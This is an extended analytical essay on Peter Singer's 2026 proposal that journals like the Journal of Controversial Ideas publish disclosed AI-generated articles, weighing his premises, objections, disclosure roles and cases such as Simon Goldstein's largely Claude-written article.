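# Peter Singer's case for publishing AI-generated articles in the Journal of Controversial Ideas

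## What Singer wrote and where the journal stands

In November 2026 the moral philosopher Peter Singer, best known for *Animal Liberation* and his arguments about global poverty, published a short essay on what academic journals should do when they receive articles written by artificial intelligence. By AI he means large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from enormous quantities of text and generate new text in response to a prompt. Journals routinely reject articles that these models wrote. Singer thinks a journal of philosophy, or of the humanities and social sciences, has no good reason to do so if the best reviewers it can find agree that the article meets its standards and the person who submitted it has declared how it was produced.

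Singer co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, but in *why reject the best?* he presents the argument as his own view, still under discussion with his co-editors, and "not the view of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*". He writes that the journal receives AI-generated articles, meaning articles whose text a language model wrote mostly or wholly, but he does not say that it publishes them.

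The Australian blog Your Democracy reposted the essay as *Why reject the best?*, with a Project Syndicate address at the foot. The Australian site Pearls and Irritations headlined it "If AI writes a brilliant paper, why shouldn't a journal publish it?"

### The journal and its pseudonyms

Three philosophers edit the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*: Jeff McMahan, now emeritus at Oxford; Francesca Minerva of the University of Milan; and Singer, who was a professor at Princeton for many years. They announced the journal in the fall of 2018 and published the first issue in April 2021. It is free to read, and donations fund it. Like most academic journals, it relies on peer review, in which other scholars read a submission and advise the editors whether to publish it.

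A month after the launch, Singer (2021) described the journal as a response to the shrinking range of acceptable discourse, even in liberal democracies. The editors explained how this happens in their first editorial, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous quoted at length in *Journal of Controversial Ideas Publishes Inaugural Issue*. Twenty years earlier, they wrote, hardly anyone but academics saw academic articles. Now any reader can paste a passage into Twitter or Facebook, where people who are likely to be outraged see the conclusion without the reasons for it, and the author may end up with death threats or a ruined career. The editors thought the more serious threats came from inside universities, from students and colleagues who wanted lectures cancelled or lecturers dismissed.

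Their remedy was to let authors publish under pseudonyms. Under the Journal of Controversial Ideas' instructions, authors who want to stay anonymous give only an email address, and the editors assign a pseudonym if they accept the paper. These authors should remove the metadata from their files and open a new email account for this purpose, preferably an encrypted one and never one that an employer could claim a right to read. They may also disguise their internet address, though the editors do not require it. McMahan, Minerva and Singer explain on the journal's home page that pseudonymous authors may claim their work later, reveal their authorship only to chosen people such as a prospective employer, or never reveal it.

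By the time the first issue came out, the editors had received 91 submissions. They had accepted 10, rejected 68 and were still considering 13, so they had accepted about one in eight of the papers they had decided on. Three of the ten authors used pseudonyms. One of them, "Shuichi Tezuka", also wrote the lead paper of the May 2026 issue under that name. An author can therefore build a body of work and a reputation of sorts in this journal without readers knowing who they are.

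The option drew criticism from the start. In July 2021 Times Higher Education's *Should academics be allowed to publish anonymously?* reported scholars' warnings that a researcher cannot stop being "an accountable moral agent". McMahan replied in the same article that people who call for accountability mean, in practice, that authors should expose themselves to online vitriol, which he did not think anyone should have to put up with. In the comments on the Daily Nous report, the philosopher Patrick Lin doubted that a handful of reviewers could keep out dangerous conspiracy theories. Robert Gressis answered that peer review was the safeguard, as at any other journal, and that an article by somebody who "may or may not be an academic" would lend a bad idea less authority than one by a named professor. His point about authority applies fairly well to AI-generated articles. Readers use the author's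 name as evidence of quality, and without it they have to rely on the article itself and the journal's decision to publish it.

The editors hope, as McMahan and colleagues put it on the home page, that pseudonyms will encourage readers to attend to the arguments and evidence in an essay and not to who wrote it. This is about as close as the journal's founding statements come to Singer's 2026 argument, and it is still not very close. The editors defend pseudonyms by pointing to the harm a writer might otherwise suffer, so publishing an AI-generated article needs a different defence.

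### The essay of November 2026

Singer opens with the journal's history, then says that, like many journals, it now receives submissions written substantially or entirely by language models. He doesn't say how many, or what the editors did with them. The editors began using Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, or how much of it. Singer bases his confidence in Pangram on a 2025 study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, who found almost no errors on longer texts, although he concedes that they tested no academic articles.

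If editors can tell which submissions a model wrote, they still have to decide what to do with them. Singer reports that the organisations and publishers involved in setting standards for journals regard this question as settled, because AI cannot be a co-author. That rule governs only who may appear in the byline. Singer goes on to challenge the broader assumption that journals should not publish articles they know to be substantially AI-generated, whoever appears in the byline. An editor could accept the byline rule and still reject this assumption. Singer says he and his two co-editors have started to discuss it because they are philosophers and enjoy probing widely accepted assumptions.

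Singer limits his own argument to publications like the journal, whose contributors are mostly philosophers, with others from the humanities and social sciences. He leaves editors elsewhere to judge how much of it applies to them. This limit is understandable, because the reviewer of a philosophy paper has nearly everything that matters on the page, whereas the reviewer of a laboratory study has to trust that somebody ran the experiment. But the limit includes social science, much of which also rests on data that someone had to collect. For example, one paper in the Journal of Controversial Ideas' *Table of Contents* (2026) for May reports a survey of 248 American faculty members about gender bias, and a reviewer cannot confirm from the text alone that 248 people answered it.

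Singer makes his argument in a few sentences. He holds that journals exist to advance knowledge and understanding by publishing the best work in a field, and that reviewers filter out whatever is badly written, unoriginal or weakly argued. If the best reviewers, human and AI, agree that an AI-generated article passes, he asks why an editor should reject it. He considers one objection, that a person who claims to have written such an article misrepresents their achievement. He replies that this is a reason not to hide an article's origin, but not a reason against publishing it. Contributors would therefore declare one of four roles, ranging from author to "corresponding agent", and editors would compare the declaration with the detector's result.

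Singer is proposing this scheme to his colleagues and to other editors, and he describes it in the conditional throughout. Contributors "might choose" a role, and if the editors accepted the article, the role and the detector's estimate "would be published alongside it". Much of the misreading probably arises because the scheme is specific enough to sound like a procedure already in use.

Singer concedes that the arrangement works only while the best detector stays ahead of the best humaniser, software that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human. If such rewriting becomes profitable, he expects an arms race that favours contributors with more money. He points out that a ban depends just as heavily on detection. A ban also loses any knowledge that good AI-generated articles would have added, and he expects that loss to grow as the models improve.

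Singer closes by asking to hear any good reasons against his view. He suspects that the resistance is partly emotional and comes from the same pride that led people to place the earth at the centre of the universe and to deny that they descended from other animals. This comparison doesn't strengthen his argument, because someone can hold a correct view out of pride, and an objection to AI-generated articles needs an answer whatever the motive behind it.

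### The journal's rules on AI

Before the essay, the published rules of the Journal of Controversial Ideas did not mention AI-written submissions. Its editorial policies describe an ordinary review procedure, in which the editor-in-chief first checks that a paper suits the journal, at least two reviewers normally read it without knowing the author's name, and the three editors decide, mainly on the reviewers' advice. The test for acceptance is more unusual, because editors and reviewers judge whether a paper is "sufficiently well-argued to contribute to our understanding of the relevant topic", not whether they believe its claims.

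That test does not mention who or what produced the argument. Taken by itself, it would admit a good AI-generated article as readily as any other, and Singer could fairly say that he is only applying his journal's standard consistently. That claim is harder to defend because the same policies explain the journal's aim in terms of people who might be deterred from publishing by fear. Editors who had such people in mind probably gave no thought to language models, so their silence is poor evidence that they meant to admit AI-generated articles.

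The Journal of Controversial Ideas' instructions for authors cover length (12,000 words at most), the removal of identifying details and the style of references. They include no request to disclose the use of AI. The journal's *Publication ethics and malpractice statement* mentions AI once, as a tool that may help the editors detect plagiarism, citation manipulation and invented data. The statement does not list undisclosed AI writing as an offence.

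The journal's rules do define authorship, though, with consequences their drafters may not have foreseen. An author must make a substantive contribution "in the form of ideas, analysis, data collection or writing", and must consent to the final version. Any one of these kinds of contribution is enough, so somebody who worked out an original argument and then had a language model write every sentence would qualify. Somebody who merely forwarded a finished text would not qualify, so the present rules have no place for Singer's corresponding agent. The editors would have to write new rules before they could publish an article on those terms.

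The contents page of the journal's most recent known issue, from May 2026, lists twelve papers and an editorial and labels none of them as AI-generated. In September, the issue list beside the Journal of Controversial Ideas' *Volume 5 (2025)* still showed no second issue for 2026. The absence of labels is weak evidence about current practice, because the editors had received all twelve papers by late February, well before the essay, and a journal with no disclosure rule would have had no label to attach.

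The editorial in that issue also does not mention AI. In *Editorial*, McMahan, Minerva and Singer (2026) marked the journal's fifth anniversary with mixed feelings, since they had meant it as "an interim solution for a temporary problem" and had hoped that academic freedom would have recovered by now. They gave the example of the philosopher Nathan Cofnas. More than 2,000 people had unsuccessfully petitioned against his appointment at Ghent because of his views on group differences in IQ. Six months later, Singer raised a different question about what a journal may refuse to print. He attributes no opinion on it to McMahan or Minerva.

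Udo Schuklenk, a bioethicist at Queen's University in Canada who sits on the editorial board of the Journal of Controversial Ideas and edits two other journals, reached a similar conclusion four months before Singer's essay. In a July 2026 post on a BMJ blog, *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) argued that editors should judge the work and leave the question of credit to funders, hiring committees and anyone else who cares about it. In his view, responsibility for an article's content comes from submitting it as its "named guarantor", not from composing it.

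That condition would be awkward for the journal on whose board he sits. A guarantor is a named human who vouches for a submission's claims and sources and accepts the consequences if they are false, but the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* lets contributors withhold their names even from the editors. If someone submitted an AI-generated article under a pseudonym, the editors would have an email address and a declaration of role but would not know whose they were.

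## Singer's argument, premise by premise

Singer does not number his premises, but the central passage of his essay comes to roughly this:

1. Peer-reviewed journals exist to advance knowledge and understanding by publishing the best work in their field.
2. If the best available reviewers, human and AI, agree that an article does this, editors have good grounds to believe them.
3. Some AI-generated articles will pass such a review.
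4. An article's provenance (who or what produced it, and how) gives editors no further reason to reject it, provided the contributor discloses it.
5. So editors should not reject such articles for being AI-generated.

Singer offers step 1 as his own view and supports it by listing the faults that reviewers look for: bad writing, imprecise claims, little that is both new and important, weak arguments, disputable evidence, neglected objections and misrepresented opponents. A reader could find all seven from the article and the literature it discusses, without knowing who wrote it. The list describes reviewing fairly, but reviewers may check only part of what editors care about. For example, editors also reject papers submitted to two journals at once, which no reviewer could detect from the text.

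Singer assumes steps 2 and 3. He states both as conditions when he asks "why should we reject" an AI-generated article if the best reviewers agree that it meets the standard. He gives no example of an article that passed, and no evidence about how well reviewers of either kind judge philosophy.

Singer argues for step 4 only by answering the objection that a contributor might misrepresent their achievement. Otherwise he poses the question and leaves anyone who wants to reject the article to come up with a reason. That is a reasonable way to start a discussion among editors, but it doesn't show that there is no other reason to reject the article.

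Singer doesn't say whether step 1 means that advancing knowledge is a journal's only purpose or its main one, and this affects how much step 4 needs defending. If it is the only purpose, an article's provenance could matter only by affecting how much the article advances knowledge. If it is the main purpose, another purpose, such as helping universities identify capable researchers, might still give editors a reason to reject AI-generated articles.

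### How much the conclusion claims

Singer could be right even if no language model had yet written a philosophy article worth publishing. He never says that good AI-generated articles are common. He goes beyond the conditional once, when he writes that a ban "misses out on the benefits" of such articles and that the loss "will continue to grow". A loss can continue to grow only if it already exists, so this claim requires step 3 to be true now.

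The evidence for that is thin. In the comments under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher and journal editor Kenny Easwaran said he was committed to the idea that a worthwhile AI-composed paper could exist. But of the dozen or so submissions he had suspected of being AI-written, only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. This probably understates the quality of AI-generated work, because an editor is more likely to suspect a paper that reads badly. Easwaran also thought that a paper with a real point and argument almost certainly had a human thinking behind it, even if a model wrote the prose.

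A much larger count points the other way. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht described running an open-source AI detector over 11,957 published philosophy papers. He set it to flag 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which came out before ChatGPT, and estimated that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. So text that has passed through a language model regularly gets through peer review. However, Noichl's count included human-written articles that a model had translated or polished, and he did not assess whether the papers were any good.

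The best single case is an article mostly written by Anthropic's model Claude, which *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published in the summer of 2026. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explained that he had supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. He compared himself to "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. The article counts as AI-generated because a model wrote most of the text, and a good journal accepted it. But it is much weaker evidence about articles to which a human contributed only a prompt. The editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, also described the publication as an experiment, so he may have had reasons to accept the paper besides its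 quality.

### Publishing an article, adopting a policy and naming an author

People debating Singer's essay can easily confuse three claims: that a journal may publish a particular AI-generated article, that it should adopt a policy of considering such articles, and that it should name an AI as an author. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* accepted only the first claim.

Svensson (2026) reported in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?") that the journal knew Claude had written the text and that Goldstein included an account of how he had worked with it. The article mentions Claude as part of its method. Brennan explained that it does not list Claude as a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow that. The editors then decided to prohibit future AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored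 Content*.

Singer's five steps support publishing an individual AI-generated article, but they don't establish that a journal should invite more. One article may deserve publication even if an open invitation would overwhelm the reviewers. To justify a policy of accepting such articles, Singer would also have to show that it was worth the time it would take. He himself says journals should publish articles that are worth the time editors spend selecting them and readers spend reading them. If editors had to work through fifty bad AI-generated submissions to find a good one, that article would still be worth reading, but the search might not be worth their time. They could then refuse the whole category without giving up step 1.

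Singer's conclusion does not require an AI author, but one of the roles his scheme offers contributors, "co-author with other humans or with AI", suggests one. A journal that printed this label would be calling the model a co-author while leaving it out of the byline. Singer could reword the role without changing the rest of his argument, and probably should, because an editor whose publisher has a rule like Wiley's might otherwise stop reading there.

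### The earlier argument in *Publishing Robots*

Three American philosophers made much the same case before Singer, who doesn't cite them. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argued that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, philosophy journals should "strongly consider" publishing it. The journal *Inquiry* published their paper online in February 2025, with Hadsell as first author.

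They define an excellent paper as one that is original (meaning not plagiarised), well-written, timely, compelling and insightful. They define strongly considering a paper as judging it primarily on its excellence, not its authorship.

Like Singer, Eva and colleagues begin with the purpose of a journal, which they think is mainly to disseminate excellent philosophy. They quote the mission statements of *Mind*, *Noûs* and other journals in support, and then test the claim on invented cases. In one, Bob wakes in the night to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He submits it with a cover letter explaining what happened, and the reviewers and editors accept the paper before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish it. They would say the same if Bob had produced the paper by throwing his laptop down a flight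 of stairs.

In another case, reviewers at a top journal accept a term paper by an undergraduate, Nikita, and the editors then learn that publication would transform her career prospects. Eva and colleagues think the editors should ignore this, whether it makes them more or less inclined to publish the paper, because a submission's effect on someone's career is a matter for hiring committees.

The sleepwriting case shows that a strange origin is no reason to reject a paper that everyone knows to be excellent. But the paper's excellence is stipulated, whereas real editors usually have to infer quality from reports by reviewers who make mistakes. The case also involves only one paper. If Bob produced ten thousand papers a night, most of them fluent but wrong, the editors would soon want a policy on his submissions.

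Eva and colleagues acknowledge that they assume AI can write an excellent paper. They call this "at least an open question" and give the example of a model that surveys an area of philosophy nobody has surveyed before. They accept that the argument would be a trivial thought experiment if models could never produce original work. They doubted that models would soon write full-length papers worth publishing. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published Goldstein's article about a year and a half after theirs.

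They also say more than Singer does about what readers would gain. They expect models to notice when philosophers are talking past one another or have missed relevant work in another field, to survey literatures too large for one person, and to prove results in formal areas such as decision theory. They compare philosophy with chess, in which programs that beat every human have helped the best players improve. The comparison suits formal philosophy best. Winning games shows that a machine's chess moves are good, but a moral philosopher has to judge a machine's argument by thinking about it, and may judge it wrongly.

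Eva and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion than Singer in one respect, because they allow journals to publish human-only volumes and some journals to remain human-only, "much like some journals are exclusive to undergraduates". An undergraduate journal turns away excellent papers by professors because it also exists to give students a start. If a journal may have a purpose of that kind, authorship can be a good reason for it to reject an excellent paper, and step 4 is not true of journals in general. Eva and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that excellent AI-generated work should be publishable somewhere. Singer writes about publications like his own and asks why "we" should reject such articles. An editor could answer that the journal has chosen to publish only human philosophy. Singer would then have to argue that this is a bad choice, and his essay contains no such argument.

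In other respects Singer adds to the earlier paper. Eva and colleagues want the person who submits an AI-generated paper to tell the editors that AI generated it, but they are neutral about what readers should see on the title page, and they suggest that editors might not tell the reviewers. Singer would publish the contributor's role and a detector's estimate with the article. He would also have AI help review papers, and asks that the human and AI reviewers agree. Eva and colleagues worry mainly about a future in which only AI reviews AI-generated papers, and philosophy drifts away from anything humans care about. Singer's condition would guard against that as long as the human reviewers could still follow the papers.

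Singer asks less of the human who submits the article than Eva and colleagues do. They require a human sponsor who has checked the paper and vouches for it, which is close to the named guarantor that Schuklenk wants. Singer's corresponding agent only has to submit the article and deal with the editors about revisions.

### Provenance as evidence of quality

One objection to step 4 does not depend on a rival view of what journals are for. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reported an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, that the writer's identity is evidence about the writing's quality. Readers don't have time to check everything, and he argues that words chosen by a human expert give them more reason to think a view deserves attention than the same words produced by a model. He adds that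 a person who approves a model's draft is a poor substitute for a writer, because it is easy to let an approximate word pass once it is on the page. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, although he does not oppose all use of language models in writing.

In the comments, Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that knowing the writer is human adds little. Another commenter answered that papers vary widely in quality even at the top journals, so knowing who wrote one still helps a reader judge it.

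Who is right depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five human-written submissions is good but only one in fifty AI-generated ones, and that reviewers accept 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 human-written submissions, 160 good papers and 80 bad ones are accepted, so two-thirds of the accepted papers are good. Out of 1,000 AI-generated submissions, 16 good papers and 98 bad ones are accepted, so only 14% of the accepted papers are good. If reviewers accept just 1% of bad papers, the share of accepted papers that are good rises to 95% for human-written submissions and 62% for AI-generated ones.

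So unless review is close to perfect, whether AI wrote an article is still evidence of its quality after review, and step 4 is only as secure as step 2. Singer can reasonably reply that the numbers give editors a reason to review AI-generated articles more strictly, perhaps with an extra referee, and he already asks for the best reviewers and for agreement among them. The gap also depends on how many AI-generated submissions are good, which will change as the models do. Schwitzgebel's argument therefore better supports suspicion of AI-generated submissions now than a permanent rule against them.

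Eva and colleagues point out that journals already ignore evidence of this kind when they hide authors' names from reviewers. But journals do this largely to be fair to unknown authors, and a language model has no career that unfair treatment could harm. Anonymous review therefore supports ignoring a contributor's reputation more clearly than it supports ignoring the fact that no human wrote the text.

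The objection is weakest when readers can check the result. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would still be worth reading if it came from an AI. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and after that they don't need to know where it came from to judge whether it is correct. Few philosophy papers can be checked this way.

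### Whether a ban has the same detection problem

Singer expects some contributors to disguise AI-generated text and lie about it, but says a ban "faces the same problem". If this parity argument works, it removes one reason to prefer a ban, but it gives no reason to prefer disclosure.

Singer's argument for disclosure over a ban partly works. Both policies require editors to recognise AI-generated articles, whether to enforce the ban or to catch false declarations. But a ban gives everyone who submits such an article a reason to hide its origin, while disclosure gives an honest contributor a way to publish. Detection mistakes would also do less harm under disclosure. A human author whom the detector wrongly flags would have the unpleasant task of disputing a label, but the article could still be published, whereas a ban may cause the author to lose the publication altogether.

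The contributors most likely to lie, however, are those who want credit for the writing, and they would still gain as much by claiming to be the author. Experience with existing disclosure rules isn't encouraging. A commenter on Daily Nous cited research by He and Bu that found only 76 of some 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance after major publishers announced their policies. The commenter blamed prejudice against AI-assisted work. If that is right, more people might disclose AI use once respected journals published such work openly, though nobody has tested this in philosophy.

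Singer's scheme also requires finer distinctions than a ban does. To enforce a ban, an editor needs to know only whether a model wrote most of the text. To check a declaration, the editor has to tell an author from a co-author with AI, and a prompter from a corresponding agent. Noichl notes in Daily Nous that AI editing and translation remain hard to distinguish from full generation. No detector could separate a prompter from a corresponding agent, since the two might submit the same text. Saying that disclosure and a ban face "the same problem" therefore slightly understates how hard disclosure is to enforce. But a ban works best on honest people, who would have declared their use of AI anyway.

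### Human pride

Singer suspects that resistance to his view is "also an emotional response", rooted in the same pride that led people to resist Copernicus and Darwin. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. An editor's vanity is not evidence of what the articles are like or how publishing them affects journals. Singer doesn't quite commit the fallacy, since he says "also" and asks to hear any good reasons against his view.

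Singer's historical examples support his argument less than they seem to. Pride may explain why people kept resisting Copernicus and Darwin once the evidence was strong, but it was the evidence that showed they were wrong. For AI-generated articles, the corresponding evidence would be good articles and reviewers who can reliably recognise them, and there is not yet much of either.

The remark about pride has some force against anyone who rejects AI-generated articles on intuition alone. If pride would make the idea feel wrong whether or not it was wrong, the feeling is poor evidence. But the remark has almost no force against a stated argument. Schwitzgebel's argument needs an answer even if pride motivates him. Commenters on his post had the same exchange. One asked whether hostility to AI writing came from fear of losing humanity's special status, and another replied that "you can just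 read their actual criticisms", such as that models are unreliable and encourage bad intellectual habits.

One study is consistent with Singer's suspicion but does not confirm it. In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026) described how Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, interviewing them and asking them to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the participants came to recognise AI's formal competence, they "sharpened the boundaries" around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Pride might have led them to move the line whenever AI reached it, but they might also have learned from experience that fluent prose and tidy arguments matter less in philosophy than they had supposed. The study cannot separate these explanations, because it had only 16 participants and there is no report that the researchers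 measured pride.

A better test for pride is whether critics hold AI to a standard that they don't apply to people. Some object, for example, that a language model is indifferent to whether what it writes is true. Eva and colleagues reply by imagining that Edmund Gettier, whose short paper on knowledge transformed epistemology, had cared only about getting tenure. An editor would have been wrong to reject the paper for that reason, and journals don't ask human authors about their motives. Critics who raise the objection only against machines need to explain the difference, and it is fair to suspect pride if they can't. The other side has motives too, since Singer enjoys questioning accepted views, but neither motive is evidence about whether his view is right.

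## What counts as an AI-generated article

Singer writes about submissions that are "substantially or entirely written by AI", and later about an article "generated by AI", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. They usually do, but a model may write an article from a human's thesis, or humans may write up ideas that a model produced. Clear examples of both appeared in the second half of 2026.

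Articles are usually classified by who wrote the text. An article is AI-generated if a language model wrote most or all of it, however many of the ideas came from a human. It is AI-assisted if a human wrote it and used a model only for limited tasks, such as editing, translation or finding objections. Editors can at least try to check this from the manuscript, but who wrote the text is a poor guide to who did the thinking.

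### From copy-editing to pressing submit

At the low end of the range of AI use, a human writes the article and a model corrects the grammar. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the editor of the journal *Ethics* suggested that authors who used an AI tool only to edit their text for clarity say so in their acknowledgments. Authors who asked a model for objections to their view would have to cite the model and put any sentences they borrowed from it in quotation marks, as they would with a person's.

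A commenter on Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* raised a harder case, in which an author gives a model a rough paragraph of twelve sentences and gets back a tight one of four. The commenter assumed the journal would not call this plagiarism, and most people would probably call it editing. But if the author does this with every paragraph, the model has written nearly every sentence of an article that a human drafted from beginning to end. Under the textual definition that article is AI-generated, which seems harsh on an author whose own draft was three times as long.

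With more AI involvement, the human supplies a thesis and perhaps an outline, the model drafts the article, and the human revises it. With still more, the human only prompts the model with a topic and accepts the article it produces. At the extreme, the human contributes nothing to the content and only submits the article.

Daniel Kodsi, who edits the *Philosophers' Magazine*, thinks AI drafting is not essentially different from older kinds of help. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) reports that he compares it to using a dictionary, following a style guide or conferring with an editor. He is right that there is no obvious gap in the range from dictionary to AI draft, but small steps can add up to a large difference. A writer who looks up a word still has to choose it and build a sentence around it, which someone who accepts a model's draft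 may not do.

Another way to divide the range is to imagine a human in the model's place. Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, reported a principle from Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, that writers may ask a language model to do whatever they may acceptably ask a human to do, other things equal. A columnist may therefore ask a model to transcribe interviews, challenge a thesis, suggest cuts or check facts, since they may ask a human assistant to do the same. Having a model write the article without disclosing it is wrong for the same reason as using an unacknowledged ghostwriter.

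This works well for the easy cases. It helps less when a contributor openly says that a model wrote the article, because fields differ in what people may ask others to do for them. A philosopher who had a research assistant draft a whole paper would meet with some disapproval, while in many sciences the head of a laboratory can be the senior author of a paper without having written any of it. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares a researcher who has a model draft a paper to this kind of senior author. The comparison is plausible if the researcher directs the project and takes responsibility for the result, as good senior authors do, but not if the researcher only typed a one-line prompt.

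### Words, ideas and checking

AI-generated articles are hard to define partly because a single scale from "human" to "AI" mixes up three contributions: the words, the ideas and the checking. The ideas include the thesis, arguments, examples and replies to objections. Checking means confirming that the cited works exist and support what the article says about them, that the conclusion follows, and that opponents would recognise their own views as described. A model can supply any of these contributions while a human supplies the others.

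Of the faults that Singer asks reviewers to look for, only bad writing and, in part, imprecision concern the wording. Unoriginality, weak arguments and neglected objections are faults in the ideas, while better checking would catch disputable evidence and misrepresented opponents. Singer believes that journals exist to advance knowledge, so the source of the sentences should matter less to him than the source of the arguments and whether anyone tested them.

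Words and ideas are harder to separate in philosophy than in most subjects, though. A model that changes "permissible" to "justified" while smoothing a sentence may change the thesis. In the twelve-sentence example, the model determined which qualifications to drop. This gives some support to Schwitzgebel's worry about authors who approve a draft that is nearly right. A commenter on his argument at Daily Nous replied that newer models seem rather good at capturing what a writer wanted to say. The commenter may be right, but writers can only check this if they already know exactly what they meant, and many philosophers work that out by writing.

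### The four roles

Under Singer's scheme, contributors choose a description of their role. An author, presumably, is someone who wrote the article. A co-author wrote it "with other humans or with AI". A prompter gave a model "a specific prompt" from which it generated the article. A corresponding agent only submitted the article and dealt with the editors about revisions. The editors would check the chosen role against Pangram's estimate, and Singer would have them print both beside any article they accepted, for example "prompter" next to "97% AI-generated".

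Singer does not define "author", but he must use the word more strictly than his journal's current rules do, because he says that anyone who claims to have written an AI-generated article misrepresents their achievement. A philosopher who supplied only the ideas would be an author under those rules but not under his scheme.

Singer's definition of a prompter suggests one prompt and one article, but a prompt can be a single line or ten pages that set out the thesis, each step of the argument and the replies to six objections. Someone who wrote the ten pages has done most of a philosopher's work and could fairly claim to be a co-author. People who work closely with a model also seldom stop at one prompt. They may send dozens, most of them corrections, and at some point a prompter becomes a co-author while still doing the same kind of thing.

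The co-author role is broader still. The philosopher David Gunkel added a note to one of his papers saying that ChatGPT had "functioned like a co-author and interlocutor" and had produced text, proposed structures and helped to generate insights. *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT*, a blog post, objects that the note does not separate the model's content from Gunkel's. The objection is fair, because a reader who finds a bad argument in the paper cannot tell whether Gunkel or ChatGPT produced it. Marking every sentence would hardly be practical after several rounds of revision, but Gunkel's note still gives more detail than Singer's label would, since the label could apply equally to someone who wrote nine-tenths of an article and someone who wrote a tenth.

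None of the roles includes checking the article, so a prompter who spent a month reading every cited work would make the same declaration as one who never opened the file.

### Simon Goldstein's article

The article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in August 2026 is the best-documented case in philosophy, and it shows how much a human can contribute to an article that a model mostly wrote. According to the account published with Goldstein's guest post on Daily Nous on 13 August, Claude wrote most of the text and Goldstein edited some of it. The thesis was Goldstein's, but he and Claude both developed the arguments, and he had the final say on what was correct.

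The byline names Goldstein alone. He disclosed Claude's part in the acknowledgments, which the journal's current layout puts at the end of the article, so anyone who sees only the first page or a citation will take it for an ordinary article by one philosopher. Singer's plan would improve on this if the journal printed the role near the title, though citations would still omit it.

Brennan probably agreed to publish the article because he saw it as an experiment. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, goes further, writing that the journal knowingly published it to spark debate about the nature of scholarship. Simon Linacre works for Cabells, a company that indexes academic journals, and he was writing after the fact. The words he quotes from Brennan are more cautious. Brennan called it "a reasonable question" whether journals should require "even more prominent disclosure" when AI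 contributes on this scale, though the article's disclosure was only a note at the end. He also thought the comments on Goldstein's post might inform the journal's eventual policy, which turned out to be a ban.

Goldstein's own reason was that he wanted to discover "new, important truths" and thought using AI well would produce more of them. That aim is very close to Singer's view of what journals are for, and it explains why Goldstein might not mind who wrote the sentences.

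Under Singer's scheme, Goldstein should not declare himself the author, since a model wrote most of the text. "Prompter" would greatly understate his contribution. The remaining option, "co-author with AI", fits him about as well as a three-word label could. It also matches his comparison of himself to a supervisor writing with a doctoral student, since both names usually go on papers they write together. But readers would not learn from the label that the thesis was his, which is probably what a philosopher would most want to know.

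### Cases that fit less well

A computer science paper from November 2026 reversed Goldstein's division of labour. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a method for solving the minimum spanning tree problem. In this problem, each link in a network has a numerical weight, and the goal is to connect every point using the set of links with the lowest total weight. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying an OpenAI model's output.

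If Khanna, Putterman and Song also wrote the text, as their simplifying and clarifying suggests, a detector might report little or no AI generation. They could then declare themselves authors in Singer's sense and pass the editors' check. They could also call themselves co-authors with AI, since the model contributed more of the substance than most human co-authors do. Singer's wording would need a small change, because he offers co-authorship with other humans "or" with AI, and this paper had both. But readers couldn't tell from either label that the central ideas came from a machine, and they know this only because the three chose to disclose it.

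The same thing can happen in philosophy and neighbouring fields, so it would not help Singer to reply that he limits his argument to them. A philosopher can ask a model for twenty new objections to a theory, pick the best and write it up in their own words. The article would count as AI-assisted and the philosopher would literally be its author, even though a colleague who had suggested the same objection would expect at least a footnote.

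A translated paper causes the opposite problem. Suppose a philosopher writes an article in Portuguese without help and has a model translate it into English. The thesis, arguments and original sentences are hers, and nobody would call a human translator the author of the article. Yet the English words came from a model, and a detector may well flag them. If it does, her truthful declaration that she is the author will seem to conflict with the evidence. She could settle the matter by sending the editors the Portuguese text, so this problem is easier to solve than the last one, but only if they ask before concluding that she lied.

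Real cases are often less clear than this. In a comment on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran noted that some people who compose papers with AI are working across languages or disciplines and rely on a model to get both the language and the discipline's norms right. A model that fits an argument to the conventions of analytic philosophy does more than translate it. The author may also struggle to catch the model's mistakes, since people who rely heavily on a translation are usually poorly equipped to check it.

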